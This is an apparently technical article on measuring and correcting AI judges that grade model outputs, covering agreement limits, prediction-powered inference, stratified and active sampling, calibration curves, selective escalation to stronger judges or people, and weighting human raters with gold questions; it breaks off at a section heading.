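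These models are old, but the theorem depends on how the judge's errors compare with those of the model it grades, so its limit still applies to a newer judge unless that judge is more accurate than the model.

### Why a high agreement rate guarantees little

Developers usually justify a judge by how often it agrees with experts. The first section gave the range of raw scores that a judge with 82% agreement could produce. Dorner and colleagues state the general rule that a judge with agreement rate g can be biased by up to 1 − g in either direction, unless the model's score is extreme. If the bias can differ from model to model, the raw scores are certain to rank two models correctly only when their true scores differ by more than 2 × (1 − g). Guaranteeing the correct ranking of two models that are two percentage points apart therefore requires an agreement rate above 99%.

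Agreement doesn't guarantee savings either. If a model's accuracy is 0.90, a judge that ignores the answers and passes a random 90% of them agrees with the expert on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of answers, as often as the judge in the running example. Its raw score is also correct on average. But its verdicts contain no information about which answers are correct, so r² is zero and the factor is 1. The developer can't exploit the lack of bias, because finding out that the bias is zero takes as many labels as measuring the accuracy directly.

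The pattern of a judge's mistakes matters more than their number. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly and marks other models against its own answers. One model gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and a second gets the same 80 plus 10 more. The judge marks the extra correct answers as wrong, so the first model scores 95 and the second scores 90. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge in this position always reverses the ranking, and that its sample efficiency factor is at most 1.125. Real models are not strictly better than one another in this way, but the effect is still visible. When Llama 3 70B, which is right on 79% of MMLU questions, marked the ten best models on a public leaderboard, their order changed considerably. A simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time, but made its mistakes at random, preserved the ranking almost perfectly.

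Youden's J is a better guide to savings than agreement is. Dorner and colleagues show that, for a judge that is better than guessing, r² lies between 4 × A × (1 − A) × J² and J. In the running example, r² is therefore between 0.35 and 0.60, and the ceiling on the factor is between 1.5 and 2.5. In their experiments, r² was usually much closer to the lower bound.

### When Rogan–Gladen beats the labels alone

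The value of r² also determines when the Rogan–Gladen estimator is worth using on a random sample of labels. When verdicts are plentiful, its factor is r² / (1 − r²), so it is more precise than the labels alone only if r² exceeds one half. In the running example the factor is 0.63, so 200 labels with Rogan–Gladen give only as much precision as 125 labels without a judge. At an r² of one half, Rogan–Gladen is as precise as the labels alone, while PPI++ is as precise as twice as many labels.

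Lee and colleagues express the condition in terms of the judge's two error rates. At a true accuracy of 0.5, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity meets the condition only if both are at least 0.854. A judge that is right 90% of the time on both good and bad answers meets it when the true accuracy is between about 0.17 and 0.83. Outside that range, the sample has so few of the rarer kind of answer that the estimator does worse than the trusted labels alone. The judge in the running example doesn't meet the condition at any model accuracy.

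The seven judges that did not meet the condition on Chatbot Arena included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, though the stronger judges came closer. The condition is equivalent to an r² above one half, so PPI++ could not have reached a factor of 2 with any of the seven. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was the only one of four judges to meet the condition, so meeting it depends on the task as well as the judge.

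Combined with the theorem of Dorner and colleagues, this means that Rogan–Gladen cannot beat the labels alone if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, because r² then cannot exceed one half. Rogan–Gladen has an advantage when the labelled items come from a different source and contain a different share of good answers.

In those cases the developer may be able to choose how many good and how many bad items the calibration set contains. Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of, say, 10 of each, estimate the judge's two error rates, and then divide the remaining budget so that

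bad items / good items = (1 / raw score − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)].

The rule assigns more labels to the kind of item on which the judge makes more mistakes and to the more common kind. In the paper's simulations with the running example's judge, this gave shorter intervals than an equal split. The gain over a random draw is less clear. With 200 labels and a true accuracy of 0.60, the rule assigns 94 labels to bad items and 106 to good ones, and the standard error is about 2% lower than with a random draw. At an accuracy of 0.90, it is about 16% lower than with an equal split but slightly higher than with a random draw. The rule assumes that sensitivity and specificity are both close to 1, but this judge's specificity is 0.7.

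The rule is also hard to apply, because nobody knows whether an answer is good until the expert has labelled it. To find 94 bad answers in the running example, the expert would have to label about 235. The rule is therefore most useful when the developer already has a pool of labelled items that the judge has not yet graded.

### Ways round the limit of two

The most promising way to raise the limit on how much a judge can multiply the value of each trusted label is to find tasks that are easier to judge than to do. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes e times as many mistakes as the model, where e is below 1, the limit rises from 2 to 2 / e. A judge that makes one fifth as many mistakes could therefore multiply the value of each label by up to 10. The running example's judge makes 0.45 times as many mistakes as the model, so its limit is 4.4, but it achieves only 1.63.

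A judge specially trained for the task can have the same advantage if there is plenty of training data. So can a general judge that grades a small, cheap model. Evaluating such models efficiently is still worthwhile because many applications use them to save money.

Another possibility is to sample the labelled items non-uniformly. A judge that is weaker overall than the model it evaluates may be stronger in some subjects, and a method that handles each subject separately could exploit this. Dorner and colleagues looked for such subjects on MMLU. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the factor was below 2 in all 57 subjects, though in most it was higher than for the test as a whole. When the two stronger models judged GPT-4, the factor exceeded 2 in six subjects for one judge and in one subject for the other.

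### Why labelling only the doubtful answers fails

An expert's time seems best spent on hard cases, such as answers the judge is unsure about or two judges disagree on. Suppose the judge in the running example marks 2,000 of the 10,000 answers as doubtful, and these contain two thirds of its mistakes. It wrongly passes 1,000 of them and wrongly rejects 200. Among the other 8,000 answers, it wrongly passes 200 and wrongly rejects 400.

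If the developer sends the expert only doubtful answers, 200 of them, the average gap between label and verdict is −0.40. Adding this to the raw score of 0.66 gives 0.26. The true accuracy is 0.60, so the correction increases the error from 6 points to 34. Splitting the labels equally between the two groups and adding the average of all the gaps gives 0.47, which is also worse than no correction.

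The developer can correct for the equal split by weighting each group by its share of all the answers. The average gap is −0.40 among the doubtful answers and +0.025 among the rest, so the overall gap is 0.2 × (−0.40) + 0.8 × 0.025 = −0.06, and the corrected score is 0.60. The same principle underlies dividing each gap by the item's chance of selection, which *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) applies to a wider class of statistics. If the developer labels only doubtful answers, no weighting can correct the score, because the other 8,000 answers had no chance of selection and the sample contains no information about the judge's errors on them.

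Correct weights remove the bias, but the split still affects the precision. These are the standard errors for 200 labels when the developer applies PPI in each group and weights the results by group size:

| Doubtful answers labelled | Other answers labelled | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 160 | 0.027 |
| 76 | 124 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.026 |
| 180 | 20 | 0.050 |

Ordinary PPI with a random sample has a standard error of 0.030. The best split lowers this modestly by giving the doubtful answers almost twice their proportional share of the labels. Giving them nine tenths of the labels produces a larger standard error than ignoring the judge, because it leaves only 20 labels to represent the other 8,000 answers.

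### Sampling by group

Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, developed this combination of grouping and PPI for evaluating language models. The groups, or *strata*, can be subjects, question types or ranges of the judge's score.

Grouping answers by the judge's verdict before sampling can make the correction unnecessary. In the running example, the judge passes 66% of the answers. Instead of drawing 200 answers at random, the developer can have the expert label 132 passed answers and 68 rejected ones, then average the share of correct answers in each group, with weights of 0.66 and 0.34. The standard error is 0.027, the same as for PPI++, because the sample has the same proportion of passed answers as the full set.

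Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested how far this overlap extends when judges give graded scores. They used three datasets of human preferences, and a fourth in which people checked whether the evidence cited by 19 question-answering systems supported their answers. Every item already had a human label, so they could hide the labels, reveal only those needed for each method, and compare the resulting estimate with the average of all the labels. In their main comparison, they divided the items into ten groups by score, labelled a quarter of the items in proportion to group size, and averaged the human labels. Adding the best PPI-type correction reduced the mean squared error by only a further 1% to 5%.

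They recommend starting with the grouped average because it needs no fitted weight and no pilot, though it does need the judge's scores before labelling begins. A developer who already has a random sample of labels can still use PPI++.

Labelling more of the items in groups where the judge is unreliable can save further labels, but often only a few. In Kim's example, there are 500 items in each of two groups, r² is 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other, and the target is the precision of 200 labels. The best allocation needs 94 labels, with 33 in the first group and 61 in the second. By Kim's formula, sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101. A poor allocation, with 150 in the first group and 45 in the second, needs 195. Across Kim's cases, the saving is at most 12.9%, when r² is 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other, and barely 2% when the values are 0.6 and 0.3.

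### Sampling item by item

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, take the idea down to single items. Each item gets its own chance of selection, which is higher where the judge is less certain, and the correction divides each gap by that chance, as in design-based supervised learning. The variance of the corrected score is

[variance of the labels + average of (label − verdict)² × (1 / chance − 1)] / N.

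The variance of the estimate is lowest when each item's chance of getting a trusted label is proportional to the square root of the expected squared gap between the judge's score and that label. For pass/fail verdicts, this is the square root of the probability that the judge's verdict is wrong. An answer with a 36% risk of a wrong verdict should therefore be three times as likely to get a label as one with a 4% risk.

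The formula also shows the danger of a judge that is confident but mistaken. Such a mistake contributes 49 to the average in the bracket if the item had a 2% chance of selection, but only 9 if it had a 10% chance. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, demonstrate the problem with survey data on approval of a presidential candidate. They deliberately trained the predictive model on little data so that it would estimate its own uncertainty poorly. Choosing respondents by those estimates gave less precise results than choosing them uniformly. Language models can cause the same problem because they are often overconfident.

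To fix this, they mix the uncertainty-based chances with uniform ones. They estimate how large the gap tends to be for each kind of item, using earlier data or the first labels to arrive. Because these estimates may be wrong, they choose the mixture with the lowest predicted variance under the worst errors within a set limit. On the survey data, this beat both uniform and purely uncertainty-based sampling. In theory the mixture is at least as precise as either one, but this is guaranteed only for large samples and good estimates of the gaps.

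Whether the robust method is worth the extra effort depends on the alternative. When Liu and colleagues adapted it to their 19 question-answering systems, it was more accurate than uniform sampling with the same pilot for 18 of them, but more accurate than the simple grouped average for only 4.

They also tried using a pilot to decide how many labels each group of items should get. Blending the pilot-based allocation with one based on the scores alone reduced the error for 17 of the 19 systems, but it helped in only one of eight set-ups with preference data. It also made the confidence intervals less reliable. On the question-answering systems, 95% intervals contained the truth only 88% to 94% of the time. Part of the problem is that the pilot labels are used twice, once to set the allocation and again in the final average. If all the pilot answers in a group happen to be correct, the group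 looks uniform and gets few further labels to offset the lucky result. A group with mixed results gets more labels, which dilute any bad luck in the pilot.

A more precise score for each model does not always produce a better ranking, as Liu and colleagues found when they compared the 19 systems. Lee and colleagues saw a related effect when they ranked six models on Chatbot Arena. GPT-4.1's raw scores gave exactly the right order in 86% of trials. A Rogan–Gladen correction based on a tenth of the votes lowered this to 46%, because the noise it added outweighed the bias it removed. With 40% of the votes used for calibration, the corrected scores gave the right order in 75% of trials, compared with 61% for the raw scores. Gemini 3 Flash's raw scores never gave the right order, but after correction with a tenth of the votes they did so in 37% of trials.

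### Choosing items to measure the judge itself

Sometimes a developer wants to know how closely a judge agrees with human raters before deciding whether to use it at all. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses other AI models to choose which items people should label. Several models score every item, and the method computes the judge's average correlation with them. It then draws 20 random subsets of the size the budget allows, and sends people the one in which that average is closest to its value over all the items. The hope is that a subset typical of the judge's agreement with other models is also typical of its agreement with people.

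They tested the method with five judges and 15 sets of human ratings, using 5 to 50 human-annotated items. On average, the error in the estimated correlation was 18.7% lower than with a random subset, and the method needed 32.5% fewer human annotations to reach the same error. For one medical dataset, they estimated a saving of $1,041.67, assuming 25 fewer annotations that would each take five minutes of an expert's time at $500 an hour.

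A developer who uses the method once can expect less than these averages suggest. It beat a random subset in only 53.8% of single trials, and in about half at a budget of 50 items. It also reduces the typical error but no longer guarantees an unbiased estimate. The chosen subset is not a simple random sample, so the guarantee behind PPI does not cover a correction based on it. The method is better suited to planning, when the developer needs to estimate the correlation to decide how many labels to buy.

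## Correcting single verdicts and deciding which to accept

Correcting the raw score in the running example removes the bias from the average but leaves all 1,800 wrong verdicts unchanged. A moderation filter, though, uses each verdict to block or release a reply, and a training run that takes its rewards from the judge uses each verdict to set a reward. For these uses, the developer has to know how far to trust the verdict on a particular answer.

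For the example's judge, the chance that a pass is truly good is 0.54 / 0.66, or about 82%, and the chance that a fail is truly bad is 0.28 / 0.34, also about 82%. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, these chances depend on the share of answers that are good. For the model with an accuracy of 0.90, the same judge's passes are right 96% of the time, but its fails are right only 44% of the time. Accepting every answer from that model would be right more often (90%) than following the judge's verdicts (88%).

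Replacing each pass with 0.82 and each fail with 0.18 gives probabilities that average 0.60, as they should. But no verdict changes, because passes stay above one half and fails stay below it, so the share of answers above one half is still 0.66. To separate the 1,200 wrong passes from the 5,400 right ones, the developer needs information that varies among the passes, such as a mark on a scale or the judge's confidence.

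### Turning a judge's output into a probability

When a judge chooses from a few labels, a lookup table can map its labels to human ones. *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) encodes each label as a one-hot vector and fits a linear map from the judge's labels to the human ones by least squares, with a penalty so small that the result is in effect a table. For each judge label, the table holds the share of each human label among the calibration items the judge gave that label, and the method outputs the most common human label.

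With about 100 labelled items per task, agreement with people rose by an average of 142% across 29 tasks and three models, but this average is misleading. Claude 3 Sonnet's average gain was 117%, but its median gain was about 7%, and its agreement fell on four tasks. Two tasks on which it had almost never chosen the human label account for nearly nine tenths of its average gain. In one, a nurse often marked replies "not medical" where the models said "non-serious", and translating one label into the other raised Claude's agreement from 6% to 80%. In the other, which involved rating the fluency of summaries, all three models ended up within half a percentage point of 80% agreement. A table that converted nearly every rating to the label people use most would produce the same pattern.

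If the judge gives a probability, a *logistic* mapping, also called Platt scaling, adjusts it with two numbers:

log-odds of a good label = a × log-odds of the judge's probability + b.

The number b moves all the probabilities up or down, and a value of a below 1 pulls extreme probabilities towards the middle. *Temperature scaling* leaves out b and divides the log-odds by a constant. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a constant of 1.75 almost perfectly calibrated a small grading model that compares answers with a reference answer. Dividing by 1.75 turns a probability of 0.90 into 0.78 and 0.99 into 0.93.

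*Calibrate, Don't Curate* uses a curve with a third number, which lets it bend differently near 0 and near 1, but its results look too good to rely on. On one benchmark, a majority vote of 38 judges was right on 70% of pairs. After recalibration, the reported loss equals that of putting about 98% probability on the right answer every time. A curve fitted to the share of votes can't add information that the votes lack. The figure would make sense if the right answer were nearly always coded the same way in the data, but then a constant prediction would do equally well.

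*Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of a good label, and fits a rising series of steps. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used it on three AI graders that marked diagnoses more strictly than a panel of experts. The team fitted a separate mapping for each grader and each of four kinds of score, using 300 expert scores of AI diagnoses and 30 of diagnoses made on the ward. Afterwards the average gap between graders and experts was zero, but isotonic regression guarantees this on the data it fits, so the result is not evidence that the mappings work on other data. The correction also narrowed the spread of scores, because it raised all of them and the highest had the least room to rise below the maximum of 5.

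The mapping has to target the quantity the developer will use. Suppose a judge gives several items the same score, but workers rate half of them 4 out of 10 and the other half 8. The calibrated score for these items is 6, the correct average. If acceptable work needs a 7, applying that cut-off to the calibrated scores rejects every item, although half are acceptable. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* found this kind of error in practice. Isotonic calibration nearly eliminated the average bias, but applying a cut-off to the calibrated scores still misestimated the share of acceptable work by 10.7 percentage points in the median case. Calibrating the probability of acceptance directly cut the overall error to 0.1 points or less.

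### Reading a reliability curve

Suppose the judge in the running example also states its confidence in each verdict. The 2,000 answers that it marked as doubtful in the previous section form the lowest band here:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Wrong verdicts | Expected labels | Wrong among the labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 5,000 | 200 | 100 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 3,000 | 400 | 60 | 8 |
| 0.75 | 2,000 | 1,200 | 40 | 24 |

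A *reliability curve* plots the share of right verdicts in each band against the stated confidence. For a calibrated judge, the points lie on the diagonal. Here they are 0.96, 0.87 and 0.40, all below it, so the judge is overconfident, and badly so in the lowest band. The *expected calibration error* is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the share of answers in each band:

0.5 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.033 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.09.

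In the lowest band, the judge is wrong more often than right, so reversing its verdicts there would leave 800 mistakes instead of 1,200. But the developer can't be sure of this from 40 labelled verdicts. The judge was wrong on 24 of them, so the true error rate in the band could be anywhere from 45% to 74%, and if it is below 50%, reversing the verdicts would add mistakes.

Using too few labels can also inflate the measured calibration error. If 200 labels fall evenly into ten bands and the judge is perfectly calibrated at 0.80 in each, chance alone produces a measured error of about 0.07. The measured error is too low, however, if the developer calculates it on the same labels used to fit the mapping. Isotonic regression matches the average label on each of its steps, so its error on those labels is zero even when the mapping is poor.

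The more flexible a mapping is, the more easily it fits chance patterns in a small calibration set. If the experts accept all six of the answers with the highest scores, isotonic regression gives every future answer in that range a probability of 1, although six out of six is still compatible with a true rate of about 61%. A logistic curve uses all 200 labels to estimate two parameters, so those six answers have little effect on it. But if the true relationship has a different shape, more labels won't correct the curve. With a small set, the logistic curve is usually the safer choice, and the developer should hold back some labels to check it.

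A judge can have a low calibration error without being useful. In the running example, a judge that reports 0.60 for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish between any two answers. Deciding which verdicts to trust requires confidence scores that are higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones, and recalibrating with a rising curve never changes the order of those scores.

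### Accepting some verdicts and escalating the rest

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) use a judge's confidence to decide whether to accept its verdict, and guarantee a limit on how often accepted verdicts disagree with people. Each judge compares two answers and predicts which one people prefer. The user sets the tolerated rate of disagreement, α, and the tolerated chance that the guarantee fails, δ. The system accepts a verdict if the judge's confidence is above a threshold. Otherwise it sends the comparison to a stronger judge, and if the strongest judge is also unsure, it abstains.

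The method chooses the threshold using the calibration set. The error rate observed above a candidate threshold may be low by luck, so the method instead uses an upper bound, which is the highest true error rate at which so few mistakes would still occur with probability δ. It tests thresholds from the strictest down and keeps the last one before the bound first exceeds α.

Suppose the developer wants at most 10% of the accepted verdicts to be wrong, and sets δ to 5%. At a confidence threshold of 0.98, 4 of the 100 accepted verdicts with labels are wrong. The bound is 8.9%, so the threshold passes. At 0.90, 12 of 160 are wrong. The observed error rate is 7.5%, which is also the true rate, but the bound is 11.9%, so the test fails and the developer accepts 5,000 verdicts instead of 8,000. Sending the remaining 5,000 answers to the expert would take 25 times as many labels as the calibration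 set. With 1,000 calibration labels and the same error rates, the bound at 0.90 would fall to about 9.2%, and the developer could accept 8,000 verdicts.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, a new verdict that the system accepts agrees with people with probability at least 1 − α. The probability of agreement is an average over all accepted items, so some kinds of item can have a much higher error rate. The guarantee also requires new items to come from the same population as the calibration set.

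On AlpacaEval, the GPT-4 judge's predicted probabilities had a calibration error of 0.217, and the confidence it stated in words was no better calibrated. To get a better measure of confidence, Jung and colleagues prompted the judge five times, each time with a few examples of a different annotator's preferences, and averaged the predicted probabilities. This *simulated annotators* method reduced the error to 0.095. Most of the improvement did not depend on real people's preferences, because examples with random labels reduced the error to 0.113.

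They tested the whole system on about 5,200 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, using 500 for calibration, a δ of 10% and 1,000 random splits. GPT-4 alone agreed with people about 78% of the time. With a target of 80%, a sequence of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 accepted 79.1% of comparisons and reached 81.7% agreement on them, and the two cheaper models gave 88.1% of the accepted verdicts. *Trust or Escalate* compares several rules at a target of 85%:

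| Rule | Comparisons accepted | Splits that reached 85% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, every verdict | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, stated probability of at least 0.85 | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, observed error in the calibration set at most 15% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Three judges, upper bound at most 15% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Requiring only that the observed error be low works about half the time, because the true error rate is as likely to be above the observed rate as below it. Using the bound raises the success rate to the guaranteed 90%. This version cost 2.8 times as much as a single pass with GPT-4, even with cheaper judges, because each judge ran five times per comparison. With one simulated annotator per judge, it cost 0.66 times as much as a single pass, and coverage fell only to 60.9%.

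#### When confidence does not track agreement

Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, object that the method assumes a judge disagrees with people less often when it is more confident. They plotted GPT-4's agreement with people against its confidence, using the earlier data and 500 further examples from AlpacaEval. Agreement did not always rise with confidence, even with simulated annotators.

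The objection affects coverage more than the guarantee. When the thresholds and their order are fixed in advance, a bad threshold can be chosen only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, which has probability at most δ whatever the shape of the curve. But a cluster of mistakes among the most confident verdicts can stop the search early, leaving the system to accept few verdicts or none. Jin and colleagues train a small network to rank agreements above disagreements, and in their experiments this met the target agreement more often. Their method needs the judge's answer under every subset of the annotators' examples, which takes 155 runs per item with five annotators and five examples each.

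Searching freely for the best threshold endangers the guarantee. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) adapts the method to factual questions. If the judge's confidence is too low, it searches the web and grades the answer again, and it abstains only if its confidence is still too low. This requires one threshold for the verdict from memory and another for the verdict after the search. On one set of trivia questions, with a tolerated error of 20%, the best judge settled nearly half the answers without searching.

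Badshah and colleagues' main version tries every pair of thresholds and keeps the pair that accepts the most answers. The proof covers a pair fixed in advance, and a pair picked from a large search is more likely to have a low error count by luck. They therefore also report a version that divides δ by the number of pairs. For a single threshold fixed in advance and a δ of 5%, 29 accepted answers without a mistake are enough to certify an error rate of at most 10%. With 200 candidate values for each threshold, there are 40,000 pairs, and dividing δ by that number raises the requirement to 130 accepted answers without a mistake.

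### How abstention can bias a comparison

A guarantee on the accepted verdicts doesn't cover the answers left out, so a ranking based only on accepted verdicts can be the reverse of the true one. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions, and the judge accepts only the 600 whose answers are easy to grade and grades all of those correctly. The model that scores higher on those 600 could still score lower on the full 1,000.

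| | Easy to grade (600) | Hard to grade (400) | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 480 correct (80%) | 160 correct (40%) | 64% |
| Model Y | 450 correct (75%) | 240 correct (60%) | 69% |

X leads by five points on the accepted answers, but Y leads on the full set. If the developer compares the models only on the accepted answers, they will pick the worse one, even though the judge meets any accuracy target.

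In practice, accepted items differ from the rest. Jung and colleagues collected three to five further human judgements on each of 600 Chatbot Arena comparisons. On average, 90% of people agreed with the majority on comparisons the system accepted, and 82% on those it declined. They consider this a good sign, because the system abstains where people also disagree and not because of superficial features such as length. However, a score based on accepted comparisons leaves out a disproportionate share of the contested ones.

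Filtering can reduce coverage more for some tasks than for others. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) filters grading criteria by how well several AI judges agree on them. As the filter became stricter, agreement with human graders on one benchmark rose from 0.66 to 0.74, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But coverage fell and remained limited for creative tasks and reasoning from evidence, so a model strong in those areas would get less credit for it. Filtering also did not fully remove the judges' leniency. They gave positive labels 56% to 63% of the time, compared with 47% for the human graders.

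The developer can avoid the bias by having people grade the declined answers, or a random sample of them, and weighting the accepted and declined groups by size. In the example, this restores Y's lead. Without this step, selective evaluation is better suited to a filter, which has to be right about what it lets through, than to a leaderboard.

### Calibration within groups

A judge can be calibrated overall and still favour one kind of answer. Suppose it reports 70% confidence that people will prefer the first of two answers. When the first answer is longer, people prefer it 60% of the time, and when it is shorter, 80% of the time. If the two cases are equally common, the overall rate is 70%, so the reliability curve doesn't reveal the bias. A single mapping from confidence to probability can't fix this, because it gives both cases the same probability.

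*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* handles such errors by modelling the judge's departures from human opinion as a linear function of features that the researcher chooses. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) goes further and searches for the groups. It defines a judge's bias in a group as

the largest value, over bands of confidence, of |average of (human label − judge's confidence)| within the group.

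*Multicalibration* aims to make this small for many overlapping groups at once. The CaLLM method gives a correction algorithm the judge's confidence and a numerical summary of how the texts of the two answers differ. The algorithm looks for regions of these inputs where the confidence is systematically wrong and adjusts it there. It can correct a preference for long answers without a variable for length if the summary reflects the pattern of errors.

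The team tested it on five sets of comparisons, with an open model of 30 billion parameters as the judge. Group error typically fell by 64% for a preference based on the order of the answers, 60% for one based on length, and 46% for one based on whether an answer came from the judge's own model family. No competing method reduced these errors by more than 36%, 22% and 31% respectively. The accuracy of the verdicts rose by 4.6 percentage points on average. Telling the algorithm which comparisons belonged to which group reduced the length error by roughly another third.

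The large gains required far more labels than most developers have. The largest dataset has 73,900 comparisons, of which five-fold testing left about 59,000 for calibration. The remaining order error was 2.8% on that dataset and 13.4% on the smallest, which has 709 comparisons. The paper reports no strong evidence of miscalibration in 12 of 14 tests, but it counts evidence as strong only if chance would produce such an error at most once in 100,000 tries, a threshold that small datasets seldom meet.

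Rare groups are a problem for any method of this kind. If ten of the developer's 200 labels fall in a group and the judge is right on eight of them, its true accuracy there could be from about half to well over 90%. The problem is worse for groups absent from the calibration data. If none of the labelled comparisons includes an answer in Welsh, the labels contain no direct evidence of how the judge treats Welsh, and any correction for Welsh answers comes from other languages that look similar in the numerical summary. The paper warns that CaLLM may not protect such groups, or groups whose errors the summary does not capture.

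### Dividing the work between AI and human raters

Escalated cases often go to ordinary raters, not to the experts assumed so far, whose labels count as correct. Ordinary raters may be less accurate than the judge, so escalating to them helps only if they are more accurate than the judge on the cases they receive.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model. High-quality raters had already labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and these labels served as the truth. An AI rater searched the web and graded each sentence 50 times. Its verdict was the most common grade, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave this grade. Separately, 475 crowd workers graded the sentences without help, giving each sentence an average of 5.5 grades.

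The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences, a single worker on 75.1%, and the workers' majority verdict on 80.6%. The team then kept the AI's verdict where its confidence was above 0.62 and used the workers' majority elsewhere. The workers decided only 280 sentences, about 15% of them. On those, they were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, so combined accuracy rose to 89.3%, or about 30 more correct verdicts than the AI alone.

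The team chose 0.62 because it was among the thresholds that worked best on these same sentences, so the gain is probably slightly overstated. A range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone. Unlike selective evaluation, the procedure gives no bound on the error rate.

Next, the team showed workers various parts of the AI's output for the 280 low-confidence sentences. Search results with selected quotations raised individual workers' accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy from 71% to as much as 86% when the AI was right but lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Quotations alone helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. In a larger follow-up with search results and quotations, the workers' majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and the combined accuracy reached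 91.3%.

Practice may account for some of that last gain, since workers from the earlier rounds could take part again. When the team later repeated the study with the same pool, individual workers without help were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%, and combining their majority vote with the AI gave 90.3%. By then, quotations no longer made a significant difference on the low-confidence sentences. Showing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made the workers less accurate.

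## Scoring human raters with questions whose answers are known

In the Google DeepMind study, every crowd worker had one vote and the majority decided. Some raters are careful and others guess, so a company that knew which were which could get better labels from the same votes. The usual way to find out is with gold questions, which have known answers but look like the rest of the rater's queue. The gold questions a rater has answered are, in effect, a calibration set for that rater.

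The company can use the results to exclude raters who do badly, retrain them, pay a bonus to those who do well, or give some raters' votes more weight. It can also put all the gold questions at the start, as an entrance test. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves, 2021) recommends that this test cover the different kinds of item in the job and be too hard to pass without understanding the instructions.

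### From gold answers to voting weights

Suppose three raters grade an answer as good or bad. One is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, whether the answer is good or bad, and they make their mistakes independently. Half of all answers are good. The most accurate rater passes this answer and the other two reject it. The probability of these three verdicts is

- 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the answer is good
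- 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if the answer is bad.

The verdicts are four times as likely for a good answer as for a bad one, so the answer has an 80% chance of being good, even though most raters rejected it.

The same calculation works for any number of raters. A pass from a rater with accuracy p multiplies the odds that the answer is good by p / (1 − p), and a rejection divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a vote, in which each rater has the weight

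ln[p / (1 − p)].

The weights here are about 2.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so the most accurate rater outvotes the other two. At least six raters with an accuracy of 0.6 would have to agree to outvote one with an accuracy of 0.9. Using the accuracies themselves as weights would wrongly let the two less accurate raters outvote the most accurate one, because 0.6 + 0.6 is more than 0.9. With log-odds weights, this panel is right 90% of the time, compared with 79% for a simple majority.

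A rater who guesses has an accuracy of 0.5 and a weight of zero. A rater who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so a pass from that rater counts as evidence against the answer.

The formula needs two adjustments in practice. If the share of good answers, A, is not one half, ln[A / (1 − A)] must be added to the sum. And if a rater is more accurate on good answers than on bad ones, passes and rejections carry different weights. Such a lenient rater rejects less often, and its rejections are stronger evidence than its passes. An evaluator with the running example's sensitivity of 0.9 and specificity of 0.7 adds ln(0.9 / 0.3) = 1.1 with a pass and subtracts ln(0.7 / 0.1) = 1.9 with a rejection.

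Adjusting individual weights cannot correct for raters who don't judge independently. If the two weaker raters copy from each other, the formula counts what is really one vote twice.

### What ten gold answers can show

The company has to estimate each rater's accuracy from gold questions, and it usually has few of them. A rater who gets 9 out of 10 right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 0.60 to 0.98 (a 95% interval), which corresponds to weights from 0.4 to 4.0. On this evidence, the top rater in the panel above might be no more accurate than the other two. With 90 right out of 100, the accuracy is between about 0.83 and 0.94 and the weight between 1.6 and 2.8.

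Excluding raters by score has the same problem. If the company keeps only raters who get at least 9 out of 10 questions right, it keeps about 5% of those whose true accuracy is 0.6 and rejects 26% of those whose true accuracy is 0.9.

A perfect score is worse still, because the formula gives a rater with 10 out of 10 an infinite weight, which overrides everyone else's answers. A simple remedy is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each rater's score, as Lee and colleagues do for a judge's error rates. A score of 10 out of 10 then gives a weight of 2.4, and 9 out of 10 gives 1.6 instead of 2.2.

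*Cheaper and Better* (2015) applies this caution when choosing raters, using a selection rule that penalises those whose estimated reliability is noisy. In a simulation with 31 raters of very mixed quality, 1,000 pass/fail items and 10 gold questions, the rule always chose fewer than ten raters, even when the budget allowed more. Their labels were more accurate than those from a larger group that used the whole budget.

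### How many gold questions are enough

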